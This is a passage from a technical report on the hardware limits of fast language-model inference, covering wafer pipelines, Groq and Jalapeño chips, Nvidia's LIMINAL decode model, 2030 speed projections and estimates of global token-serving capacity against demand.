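| 0.1 to 0.2 ms | B, token 1 | A, token 1 | idle | idle |
| 0.2 to 0.3 ms | C, token 1 | B, token 1 | A, token 1 | idle |
| 0.3 to 0.4 ms | D, token 1 | C, token 1 | B, token 1 | A, token 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 ms | A, token 2 | D, token 1 | C, token 1 | B, token 1 |

Once the pipeline is full, it produces a token every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 tokens per second in total. User A still receives one every 0.4 milliseconds, or 2,500 per second, the same as with no other users.

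More stages would not help A. If eight wafers each held half as many layers, the token would pass through the same layers but make four more transfers. Throughput would double only if eight users' tokens were in the pipeline at once.

To serve more users than there are stages, the operator can send several users' tokens through together as a micro-batch. The number of requests in progress is then the number of stages times the micro-batch size. Larger micro-batches raise throughput but make each stage somewhat slower.

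Prefill has no such difficulty, because software can cut a long prompt into pieces and send them through one behind another.

The time per token for one user is:

time per token = time in all the layers + number of transfers × delay per transfer

Reducing the first term requires faster memory or tensor parallelism within each stage; a pipeline alone does not reduce it. With 8-bit weights, a layer of Llama 3 70B occupies 0.875 GB, about as much as four first-generation Groq chips hold. If only one chip at a time worked on a token, reading all the model's weights would take 0.88 milliseconds. If the four chips that hold each layer read their shares simultaneously, it would take 0.22 milliseconds, not counting communication.

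### Why GPUs rarely need a pipeline

Erdil argues that pipeline parallelism on GPUs is usually a worse form of data parallelism. Suppose eight GPUs serve 64 users. If each GPU runs its own copy of the model, it handles eight users. If the GPUs form an eight-stage pipeline, eight micro-batches must be in progress to keep them all busy, so each GPU still handles eight users at a time. Speed and throughput are about the same, but the pipeline has to send data between stages, while the separate copies do not communicate.

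Pipelines are more useful in training, where separate copies of the model have to exchange their weight updates, and combining copies with pipelines reduces this traffic. A model that only generates text has no updates to exchange.

The remaining advantage is that a pipeline divides the weights, which matters only if memory is short. Erdil shows that on an H100 it seldom is. The chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 GB, so at more than 41 tokens per second it cannot read everything it stores for each token. Extra memory would be of no use at such speeds. (The argument is weaker for a mixture of experts, because the chips must store many experts that a small batch never uses.)

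The same calculation gives the opposite result for SRAM. A first-generation Groq chip can read all 230 megabytes of its memory in 2.9 microseconds, so memory capacity would stop being the constraint only above about 350,000 tokens per second. Data parallelism across single chips is also impossible for Llama 3 70B, because one copy of the model is 300 times as large as a chip's memory. Erdil names Groq's chips as the main exception to the rule.

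Slow connections between wafers give Cerebras another reason to use pipelines. A Turbo wafer exchanges data with other wafers at 300 GB per second, a third of the rate of a single GPU in an NVL72 rack, and each transfer through a switch takes about 3 microseconds. Xie and colleagues consider this too slow to spread a layer's experts over several wafers, particularly because some experts receive more tokens than others. A pipeline uses the network much less because only a token's intermediate result passes from one wafer to the next, once per stage.

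### Three trillion parameters on 59 wafers

Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, explains how the company would divide Kimi K3, an open Chinese model with about 3 trillion parameters:

1. At 4 bits, the weights occupy 1,500 GB. Divided among 93 layers, that is about 16 GB per layer.
2. In 69 of the layers, a cheaper kind of attention keeps a small record of fixed size for each request, however long the text. Two of these layers fit on one 44 GB wafer, so they need 35 wafers.
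3. The other 24 layers use full attention and need a KV cache. Each gets its own wafer, which leaves 28 GB for the cache.

The total is 59 wafers, although 35 could hold the weights alone.

Chieng gives the delay between wafers as about 2 microseconds. Each token makes 59 transfers, including the return to the first wafer, so the delays add up to 0.12 milliseconds per token. On GPUs running the same model, two 5-microsecond all-reduces per layer would take 0.93 milliseconds per token.

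Cerebras says it can run models of this size at 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second, but Chieng uses Kimi K3 as an illustration and reports no measurement for it. At 2,000 tokens per second without speculative decoding, each token would take 0.5 milliseconds. Transfers would take about a quarter of that, and reading the weights would take less than 0.1 milliseconds. Most of the time would therefore go to other work, such as arithmetic and moving data between cores on the same wafer.

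The pipeline also makes the shortage of memory worse. It needs at least 59 requests in progress to keep every wafer busy, and each request needs space for its cache. If all 59 had long texts, each could use only about 475 megabytes on a full-attention wafer. Cerebras divides the model into more stages than this example does, so it needs even more requests in progress.

Xie and colleagues estimate that running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and handles texts of up to a million tokens, takes at least 20 or so wafers. Serving 256 requests at once takes about 40, which cost more than $20 million and draw a megawatt of power. Xiaomi reached 1,000 tokens per second with a trillion-parameter model on only eight GPUs, though for far fewer users.

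### Measured speeds

Willison has recorded the speeds of these chips since 2024, mostly from the makers' announcements. Two results from August 2026 are for newer systems. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) gives Cerebras' speed for an OpenAI flagship model, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* covers a test by Artificial Analysis.

| Chip | Model | Parameters | Tokens/s | Date | Source |
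|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, first generation | Llama 3 variants | 8 billion; 70 billion | 1,050; 330 | Jul 2024 | Willison |
| Cerebras | Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 450, then 2,000 | Aug and Oct 2024 | Willison |
| Cerebras | Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | 1,100 | Feb 2025 | Willison |
| Cerebras | Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion, 35 billion active | 2,000 | Aug 2025 | Willison |
| Taalas | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 17,000 | Feb 2026 | Willison |
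| Cerebras | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | undisclosed | 1,000, then over 1,200 | Feb 2026 | Willison |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | up to 750 | Aug 2026 | Er |
| Groq 3 | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 3,400 | Aug 2026 | StorageReview |

Cerebras made Llama 3.1 70B run more than four times as fast within two months. It used the same generation of wafer throughout, so most of the gain must have come from software, and the first service ran well below the hardware's limit.

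The Groq 3 result is the only one in the table from an independent tester, Artificial Analysis. Groq 3 was four times as fast as the next platform, and its speed is impressive because the text was 100,000 tokens long. However, Artificial Analysis tested it on a private endpoint before release, while the competing figures came from public services that other customers were also using.

GPT-5.6 Sol is probably the most capable model in the table, and as of August only selected customers had access to it at this speed. Xie and colleagues expected the older Cerebras system to reach 2,000 tokens per second on leading models and its successor nearly 4,000. GPT-5.6 Sol runs at 750 tokens per second, well below both estimates, so they look optimistic for large models in commercial use.

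Cerebras also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and the Ultrafast version finished in less than a fifth of the standard version's time, with no loss of quality. In another test, the Ultrafast version answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours. The GDPval result is better evidence of the hardware's effect because it compares two versions of the same model.

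### How the designs reached the main suppliers

Nvidia made a $20 billion deal with Groq on Christmas Eve 2025, according to 3DTested. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* calls it an "acquihire", a deal made mainly to hire a company's staff. Samsung manufactures the Groq 3 chip, which entered full production in August 2026. Nebius is the first cloud company to adopt it.

Nvidia intends the new rack to work alongside its GPUs. Rubin GPUs process the prompt, keep the KV cache in their HBM and compute attention, while the Groq chips run the experts. This leaves the Groq chips' SRAM free for weights, but each token's data has to go from the GPUs to the Groq chips and back in every layer. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, Nvidia claims up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB200 rack at 400 tokens per second per user. Even at 4 bits per weight, such a model would need about eight Groq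 racks to hold its weights.

OpenAI announced its partnership with Cerebras on January 14, 2026, and released Codex-Spark four weeks later. By August, Cerebras had a $25.4 billion backlog of orders, according to Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip*.

Cerebras now also combines its wafers with GPUs. Prefill depends mainly on arithmetic, so it makes poor use of fast SRAM. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports that moving prefill to AMD GPUs raised throughput per megawatt fivefold without slowing generation. That figure comes from a few hours of traffic for one model, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. On December 1, NVIDIA announced a similar arrangement, with its GB300 racks handling prefill for Cerebras systems.

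According to Xie and colleagues, a disadvantage of all such combinations is that the buyer fixes the ratio of one chip to the other when ordering the hardware, but the mix of work changes. For example, reasoning models increased the share of decode, and agents later reduced the amount of prefill because so much of their input is already in a cache. An operator with only GPUs can reassign them between prefill and decode as the mix changes.

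### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI took the more flexible approach with its own inference chip, Jalapeño, unveiled with the chip company Broadcom in June (OpenAI, 2026). The same chips do prefill and decode, and the weights are in HBM. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives the chip's memory bandwidth as 15.4 TB per second, a tenth of a Groq 3 chip's.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares it with Nvidia's racks on InferenceX, with about 8,000 tokens of input and no speculative decoding on either side:

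| Model | Parameters | Jalapeño (tokens/s per user) | Nvidia rack (tokens/s per user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 1,459 | 535 (GB200) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 700 | 169 (GB300) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 694 | 182 (GB300) |

Jalapeño's speed advantage over Nvidia comes mainly from shorter fixed delays, not from memory bandwidth. At 4 bits, eight Jalapeño chips could read DeepSeek R1's active weights in about 0.15 milliseconds, but each token takes 1.43 milliseconds. Each group of cores has its own section of HBM nearby, and a separate network synchronizes the groups, so the chip spends less time synchronizing cores and waiting for memory.

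Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. They add that the texts were short and that there were no results for agents. They also say Rubin would be a fairer comparison, because it too uses the newest HBM. Software may also account for some of the gap, since TileRT ran GLM-5 at 494 tokens per second on eight of Nvidia's B200s. However, speculative decoding should make Jalapeño considerably faster.

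OpenAI's engineers also showed Codex-Spark running on Jalapeño, a chip that does not depend on large amounts of SRAM, at 1.2 milliseconds per token. That is about 830 tokens per second, roughly two thirds of the model's speed on Cerebras.

OpenAI planned to install the first Jalapeño systems by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually during 2027, with most of the output late in the year. In Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI's head of hardware said the company will still need chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras.

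## What future hardware would allow: Nvidia's study of decode limits

Jalapeño, Groq 3 and Cerebras' wafers differ in bandwidth, memory size and communication delay, so we can't tell from their speeds how much each matters. Davies, Crago and colleagues separated the three effects in a mathematical model of current and hypothetical chips in *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025). They found that chips with much faster memory could run large models at 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second with long texts, but that reaching 10,000 would require changes to models or algorithms. A projection from chipmakers' plans and Erdil's scaling rules suggests that 2030 hardware could run the same model about 4.6 times as fast as Nvidia's 2025 GPUs.

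### Reading time plus delay

Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, call their model LIMINAL. It describes a chip by its arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory size and the time it needs for one exchange with other chips. The time per token is then:

time per token = the larger of arithmetic time and memory time + communication delay

Chips can compute while they read, so only the slower of the two counts. Memory time is the time all the chips together need to read the weights and KV caches. The delay comes on top, because in this model a chip does nothing else while it waits for an exchange:

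communication delay = layers × 3 × delay per exchange

Of the three exchanges per layer, two are for attention and one is for the feedforward block. (Erdil's model has four exchanges per layer.) Davies and colleagues assume that an exchange takes 0.2 microseconds among fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds among more. If the model needs a pipeline, each stage adds 0.1 microseconds.

Their baseline chip has 96 GB of HBM3 and reads 4 TB per second. With 8-bit weights, one user and about 4,000 tokens of text, LIMINAL gives these speeds in tokens per second:

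| Chips | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 486 | 86 | 52 |
| 32 | 1,200 | 290 | 196 |
| 128 | 2,100 | 776 | 661 |

The figure of 776 for Llama 3.1 405B has two parts. The weights and cache occupy 378 GB, and the model has 126 layers. Counting 1,024 GB to the terabyte, as the study appears to do:

reading: 378 GB ÷ (128 × 4 TB per second) ≈ 0.72 milliseconds

delay: 126 × 3 × 1.5 microseconds ≈ 0.57 milliseconds

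The total is 1.29 milliseconds, of which delay makes up 44%. The arithmetic would take only 3 microseconds. On eight chips, reading from memory takes 11.5 milliseconds and the delay is less than 0.1 milliseconds. Sixteen times as many chips therefore make the model nine times as fast.

The DeepSeek-V3 column is too low because, in this version of the study, the chips read all of the model's weights for every token, although each token uses only a small share of them.

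### Faster memory needs shorter delays

Davies and colleagues replaced the baseline's HBM3 with four alternatives. The first is HBM4, the next generation of HBM. The second is 3D-stacked DRAM, which sits directly on top of the processor. This provides more bandwidth but leaves room for only 36 GB. The other two keep everything in SRAM, one on ordinary chips and one on a wafer.

Applying the study's formula to Llama 3.1 405B shows how bandwidth and delay interact. In this table, 128 chips work on each layer. The SRAM chips have so little memory that holding the model takes a pipeline of six 128-chip groups.

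| Memory | Bandwidth per chip | Tokens/s with 10 µs per exchange | Tokens/s with 1.5 µs | Tokens/s with 0.2 µs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 4 TB/s | 222 | 776 | 1,250 |
| HBM4 | 18 TB/s | 254 | 1,380 | 4,240 |
| 3D-stacked DRAM | 30 TB/s | 258 | 1,510 | 5,820 |
| SRAM | 117 TB/s | 263 | 1,690 | 9,900 |

If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, increasing bandwidth 29-fold makes the model only 18% faster. At 0.2 microseconds, the same increase makes it eight times as fast. Even then, the returns diminish. Moving from HBM3 to HBM4 multiplies bandwidth by 4.5 and speed by 3.4, while moving from HBM4 to SRAM multiplies bandwidth by 6.5 and speed by only 2.3. Davies and colleagues conclude that doubling or quadrupling HBM3's bandwidth brings large gains and that further increases bring much smaller ones.

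Nvidia's study also found that cutting the delay per exchange between chips below 2.5 microseconds speeds up decoding substantially, and that the gain is larger with faster memory. But using more chips can be faster even when each exchange takes longer. With HBM3, 128 chips at 10 microseconds per exchange run Llama 3.1 405B more than twice as fast as eight chips at 0.2 microseconds.

The study's wafer consists of 25 connected dies (a die is a single piece of processor silicon). It reads 2,250 TB per second and completes an exchange in 0.8 microseconds. If one wafer works on each layer, Llama 3.1 405B needs 0.16 milliseconds per token for reading and 0.30 for delays, so it runs at about 2,100 tokens per second. The 128 HBM4 chips together have slightly more bandwidth, so the wafer's advantage over HBM4 with 1.5-microsecond exchanges comes mostly from its faster exchanges.

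The study's range of 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second is for texts of 128,000 tokens on 3D-stacked DRAM, SRAM or wafers. The formula gives about 1,490 for Llama 3.1 405B on 3D-stacked DRAM and 2,770 for DeepSeek-V3 on SRAM, matching the two ends of that range. Davies and colleagues still prefer DRAM, a category that includes HBM. They found the SRAM and wafer designs nearly ten times less cost-effective when serving many users cheaply at low speeds, for a small model with short texts. A DRAM system can switch between fast service for a few users and cheap service for many.

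### Why 10,000 tokens per second is hard

At 10,000 tokens per second, a token takes 100 microseconds. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so each layer would have 0.79 microseconds for three exchanges and all its reading. At 1.5 microseconds per exchange, the model could not exceed 1,760 tokens per second even if reading took no time.

Davies and colleagues therefore conclude that such speeds require smaller models, shorter texts or algorithms that produce tokens in parallel. Speculative decoding is one such algorithm, but the study leaves it out. At the 6.3 tokens per forward pass that Xiaomi reported for coding, 10,000 tokens per second would take about 1,600 passes per second, which is within the study's range. The finding is therefore better read as a limit on forward passes per second than on tokens per second.

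The same applies to the claim that no HBM3 hardware can reach 1,000 tokens per second on models as large as Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3 with long texts. Xiaomi's UltraSpeed passed 1,000 tokens per second with the help of drafting, but Xiaomi did not report that speed for long texts.

### How far real systems fall short

LIMINAL assumes that chips always read at full speed and that software adds no delay. Davies and colleagues ran a single matrix multiplication from Llama 3.1 405B on an H100, and it took 736 microseconds, compared with LIMINAL's prediction of 146. They attribute the difference to the time needed to start the program and to poor prefetching, which often left the chip waiting for data it could have loaded earlier. They also compared LIMINAL with a detailed simulation of an unnamed commercial chip, which gave speeds 44% to 64% of LIMINAL's.

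Complete systems show a similar gap. For Llama 3.1 70B on eight H200s, the formula gives about 530 tokens per second, while NVIDIA measured 184. For the 405-billion-parameter model, it gives about 95, while NVIDIA measured 56. The smaller model falls further short because its forward pass is shorter, so fixed delays take up a larger share of it.

The study's newest version, *LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), reports an average error of 7.6% for models on existing hardware. Sankaralingam, a co-author, published reviews of the study written by language models in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), which help explain the improvement. According to these reviews, the comparison with real GPUs includes 4 microseconds for starting each program and 10 microseconds for each all-reduce. (The reviews give the error as 14.3%, apparently from a different version.) The predictions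 for future hardware assume 1 microsecond per all-reduce, so the low error does not apply to them. The tests also used at most eight H100s and 8,000 tokens of text, while the predictions extend to 128 chips and 128,000 tokens.

The assumption of 1 microsecond matters most. It is the sum of delays that chipmakers have announced or consider possible, such as 250 nanoseconds for a switch, and it requires switches that add up the partial results themselves. *SiFAR* achieved 2.44 microseconds on H200s with such a switch, and took barely longer with eight GPUs than with two, so one review's description of the assumption as "science fiction" seems too harsh. But none of the tests described so far completed an all-reduce among 128 GPUs in close to a microsecond.

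The reviewers also object that the baseline bandwidth of 4 TB per second is half that of Nvidia's B200. This criticism is weaker because the study models a single die and a B200 contains two.

### A later estimate of 5,000 tokens per second

In a later talk, *Serving Intelligence*, Sankaralingam said that established technology can "easily" reach 5,000 tokens per second per user. The talk covers more models than the July 2025 study, all on GPUs with HBM3:

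| Model | Total parameters | 8 GPUs (tokens/s) | 128 GPUs (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 80 | 780 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 381 | 2,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 522 | 2,400 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | does not fit | 2,600 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 3,200 | 5,000 |

DeepSeek-V3 is ten times as fast on eight GPUs as in the earlier study, apparently because the newer calculation counts only the experts that a token uses. On 128 GPUs it is less than four times as fast as on eight. At that scale, reading takes only about a quarter of the time per token, and delays take most of the rest.

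Only GPT-OSS 120B reaches 5,000, and it uses about 5 billion parameters per token. For a trillion-parameter model, the talk supports closer to 2,600. Both figures are theoretical limits, and even Jalapeño ran GPT-OSS 120B at less than a third of 5,000.

Sankaralingam sets the next goals at 50,000 and 100,000 tokens per second and expects them to require new algorithms and more flexible hardware. According to the reviews of the newer study, 3D-stacked DRAM could reach 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second if an all-reduce takes less than a microsecond.

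### Chips planned for 2027 and 2028

Some of the study's hypothetical chips now have real counterparts:

| Chip in the study | Memory | Bandwidth | Closest real chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | half of a B200 |
| HBM4 | 192 GB | 18 TB/s | Rubin: 288 GB, 19.2 TB/s on two dies |
| 3D-stacked DRAM | 36 GB | 30 TB/s | none in Nvidia's announced plans |
| SRAM | 0.5 GB | 117 TB/s | Groq 3: 0.5 GB, 150 TB/s |
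| Wafer | 11 GB | 2,250 TB/s | Cerebras WSE-3: 44 GB, 21,000 TB/s |

Real GPUs contain several dies, so whole systems are easier to compare. The study's 128 HBM3 chips have a combined bandwidth of 512 TB per second, slightly less than a GB300 rack's 576. A Vera Rubin rack has about 1,380, and the study's HBM4 system has 2,300. Nvidia plans to reach that level with Kyber, a rack of 144 GPU packages, which would have about 2,760 TB per second even if each package only matched Rubin's bandwidth.

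Nvidia has changed Rubin's planned memory bandwidth twice. It first announced 13 TB per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. It later raised the figure to 22, then lowered it to 19.2 in September 2026 without an announcement, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). The bandwidth of the links between GPUs fell at the same time, from 3.6 to 3.0 TB per second. Under the cube-root rule, the cut in memory bandwidth lowers a model's top speed by only about 4%.

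The next GPU, Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027. In early 2026, Nvidia planned to give it four compute dies and 1 TB of HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). A shortage of HBM has put that plan in doubt. In August, Nvidia was reportedly testing versions with much less memory (Li, 2026, *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*), including some with only 192 GB of ordinary HBM4 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*). By September, it was reportedly moving toward stacks of eight memory layers instead of 12 (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*).

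Smaller memory would barely reduce a single user's speed, because 144 GPUs with 192 GB each could still hold 27 TB. It would mainly limit how many users' caches fit. Returning to HBM4 would reduce speed more, because it would also reduce bandwidth.

Kyber may also arrive late. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, notes that Nvidia's chief executive did not address rumours of a delay from 2027 to 2028, although the company said its roadmap was intact. Beyond Kyber, SemiAnalysis describes systems called NVL576 and NVL1152, which use optical links to join several racks. They could help operators spread the experts of a very large model over more GPUs, but would do little for a single user without faster exchanges between GPUs.

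Feynman follows in 2028. Jon Peddie Research (2026) lists three main changes: GPU dies stacked on top of each other, a custom form of HBM, and a 1.6-nanometre manufacturing process. Stacking processor dies is different from stacking memory on the processor, so Feynman may not use the 3D-stacked DRAM described in the study. Nvidia has not said how fast the custom HBM will be. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (2026) suggests it could be a variant of HBM4E or HBM5. The same outlet gives a speed of 4 TB per second for a single stack of HBM4E from the memory maker SK hynix.

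### A projection to 2030

The projection starts from Nvidia's B300, a 2025 GPU with 8 TB per second of bandwidth, because the first Vera Rubin racks were only just reaching cloud companies in November 2026. It assumes that by 2030, bandwidth per GPU will be six times as high and the delay per exchange will be a quarter as long.

Six times the B300's bandwidth is 48 TB per second, which would take 12 of SK hynix's HBM4E stacks. Five years of growth at past rates would multiply the B300's bandwidth by 4.1 to 8.9. The low end assumes 33% growth per year, the rate behind the 17-fold increase from 2012 to 2022 that Ma and Patterson reported. The high end assumes 55% per year, the rate from the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, which was partly due to Nvidia putting two dies in one package.

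Arithmetic speed has grown faster, by about 70% per year for 8-bit numbers from the H100 to Rubin, but this mainly helps prefill and large batches.

The assumption about delay is less certain. In *SiFAR*'s tests, a standard all-reduce among eight GPUs took 5.11 microseconds. *SiFAR*'s own method cuts that in half. Halving it again would bring it to about 1.3 microseconds, which is between the 1 and 1.5 microseconds that the two versions of LIMINAL assume for 128 chips.

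Under Erdil's rules, top speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth and with the two-thirds power of the reduction in delay:

6^(1/3) × 4^(2/3) ≈ 1.8 × 2.5 ≈ 4.6

LIMINAL's formula gives nearly the same result. For Llama 3.1 405B on 128 chips, raising bandwidth from 4 to 24 TB per second and cutting latency from 5.11 to 1.3 microseconds increases the speed from about 380 to 1,660 tokens per second, or 4.4 times.

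Other assumptions give these gains:

| Bandwidth by 2030 | Delay unchanged | Delay halved | Delay cut to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 times | 1.6× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| 6 times | 1.8× | 2.9× | 4.6× |
| 8.9 times | 2.1× | 3.3× | 5.2× |

Uncertainty about bandwidth changes the result by about 30%, while uncertainty about delay changes it by a factor of 2.5. A forecast based only on the memory in Nvidia's roadmap would therefore leave out delay, the more important variable.

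OpenAI's Jalapeño suggests that much shorter delays are possible. It ran Kimi K2.5 at 694 tokens per second, against 182 on a GB300 rack. Its bandwidth is 1.9 times the B300's, which by the cube-root rule would make it only 1.24 times as fast. To explain the rest of the gain, its delays would have to be about a fifth as long. Some of that difference may come from the Nvidia rack's software, in which case better software could shorten the delays there too.

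If the rack's 182 tokens per second rises 4.6-fold, the same model would run at about 830 tokens per second in 2030 while still generating one token per pass. Jalapeño is already close to that speed, so the projection may be too low for the best systems.

### More tokens per pass and larger models

Speculative decoding multiplies this speed by less than the number of tokens it yields per pass, because checking a draft means reading more experts. For Xiaomi's model, this roughly tripled the reading, which by the cube-root rule makes each pass about 1.5 times as long. The model would therefore run about 2.9 times as fast on agent tasks, where each pass yields 4.3 tokens, and about 4.3 times as fast on coding, where it yields 6.3. These estimates leave out the time needed to write the draft. A service that already uses speculative decoding would gain only if more of its drafted tokens were accepted.

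Larger models, by contrast, run more slowly. A dense model with ten times the parameters runs about a third as fast under Erdil's square-root rule. For a mixture of experts, the number of active parameters is the better measure of size, and it may grow more slowly than the total.

Starting from 182 tokens per second on the GB300 rack, these effects combine as follows:

| Tokens per pass | GB300 rack, same model | 2030, same model | 2030, 4 times the active parameters | 2030, 10 times the active parameters |
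|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 830 | 420 | 260 |
| 4.3 (agents) | 540 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 780 |
| 6.3 (coding) | 790 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 1,100 |

These speeds are for systems that serve few users at a time. At standard prices, operators use larger batches, and they could use faster hardware to lower their costs instead of raising speed. If they used the whole 4.6-fold gain to raise speed and kept models the same size, GPT-6 Astra would go from 45 tokens per second to about 210, and Claude Fable 5.2 from 103 to about 470. A model with 21 times as many active parameters would cancel the gain.

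## Serving very large models to many users: speed, copies and total capacity

An operator can use better hardware to generate faster, to serve more users or to run a larger model, and a gain in one leaves less for the others. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second at the end of 2025 if they had all served one large model at ordinary speeds.

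### From one rack to total capacity

The estimate assumes that every GB200 and GB300 GPU runs Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s by then, enough for 48,000 racks of 72. These GPUs made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the true total would be higher.

Epoch AI considered three types of request, each with 1,000 tokens of output. The input is 8,000 tokens for general use, 25,000 for a typical coding agent and 128,000 for an agent with a long history. Every user gets at least 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI regards as the minimum for acceptable service.

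For the shortest requests, a GB200 rack with B users has four jobs:

1. **Prefill arithmetic.** Each input token takes 64 billion operations for the weights. For 8,000 tokens that is about 0.7 milliseconds per user at the rack's full 4-bit rate, and attention raises it to about 1 millisecond.
2. **Prefill reading.** At 4 bits the weights occupy 500 GB. The rack reads them once for the whole batch, in 0.9 milliseconds.
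3. **Decode arithmetic.** This takes 0.5 milliseconds per user for all 1,000 output tokens.
4. **Decode reading.** The rack reads the weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds. Reading each user's cache of about 280 megabytes 1,000 times adds 0.5 milliseconds per user.

Prefill mostly occupies the arithmetic units and decode mostly occupies the memory, so serving software can run them together. It cuts new prompts into pieces and processes a piece during each decode step, a technique called chunked prefill. The time for the whole batch is then:

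time = the larger of (1.5 ms × B) and (869 ms + 0.5 ms × B)

The two are equal at 869 users. Beyond that point, arithmetic is the limit, and the rack produces 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 per second. With 25,000 tokens of input, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users. Epoch AI added speculative decoding and a more detailed treatment of attention, and calculated a little over 600,000 tokens per second for the short requests.

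Epoch AI then compared its formulas with 111 InferenceX runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. The formulas fit best when they assumed that chips achieve 65% of their arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These losses reduce the rack's estimated output to about 400,000 tokens per second, enough for about 11,000 users at 35 tokens per second each. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the largest Kimi test systems were much smaller than a full rack.

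Scaled up to all 48,000 racks, the results are:

| Input per request | Output tokens/s | Input and output tokens/s | Simultaneous users at 35 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion | 14 million |

Output falls 40-fold from the first row to the last, but total tokens processed fall less than threefold. Much of the drop in output therefore comes from processing more input tokens for each output token.

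The last row is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treats every request as a single turn, so the rack has to process the whole prompt each time, but a real agent's server usually has most of the prompt cached already. In SemiAnalysis' recorded coding sessions, nearly all of the input comes from a cache, and the median request has only 444 output tokens (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*).

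SemiAnalysis notes that the caches of long conversations fill the GPUs' HBM, so operators have to move some of them to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test of this approach by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300s with 512 active coding sessions, for eight hours per setup. With HBM alone, 60% of the prefill work went to text the system had already processed. Adding shared solid-state storage raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold, and the share of successful requests that received a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells such storage, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

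### Whether demand will outgrow supply

Epoch AI expected a shortage because it projected that capacity to serve a model of fixed size would grow 3.4-fold per year, while the available measures of demand were growing about tenfold per year.

Total use in early 2026 was still low enough to serve. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, which would include about 130 million output tokens per second if its requests had eight input tokens for every output token. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion tokens per second.

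Heavy use by programmers could change this quickly. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's employees averaged about 1 million a day. About 47% of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers used AI daily in mid-2025. If all of these daily users used as much as Meta's employees or Apple's heaviest users, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

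With demand growing tenfold and supply 3.4-fold from those levels, demand would overtake supply after these intervals:

| Input per request | Starting from 4 billion tokens/s | Starting from 200 million tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 | 5 months | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 | already short | 10 months |

The range is too wide to predict when a shortage would occur. The higher starting point assumes that normal use worldwide matches a spending limit at one rich company, and the growth figures combine tokens from small and large models. The direction of the trend is easier to defend for long requests. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, cites OpenRouter data indicating that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

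*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) later reported that token prices had fallen sharply in the months before October 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage. But prices can fall because customers move to smaller models or because companies compete harder, and Epoch AI's warning was about large models.

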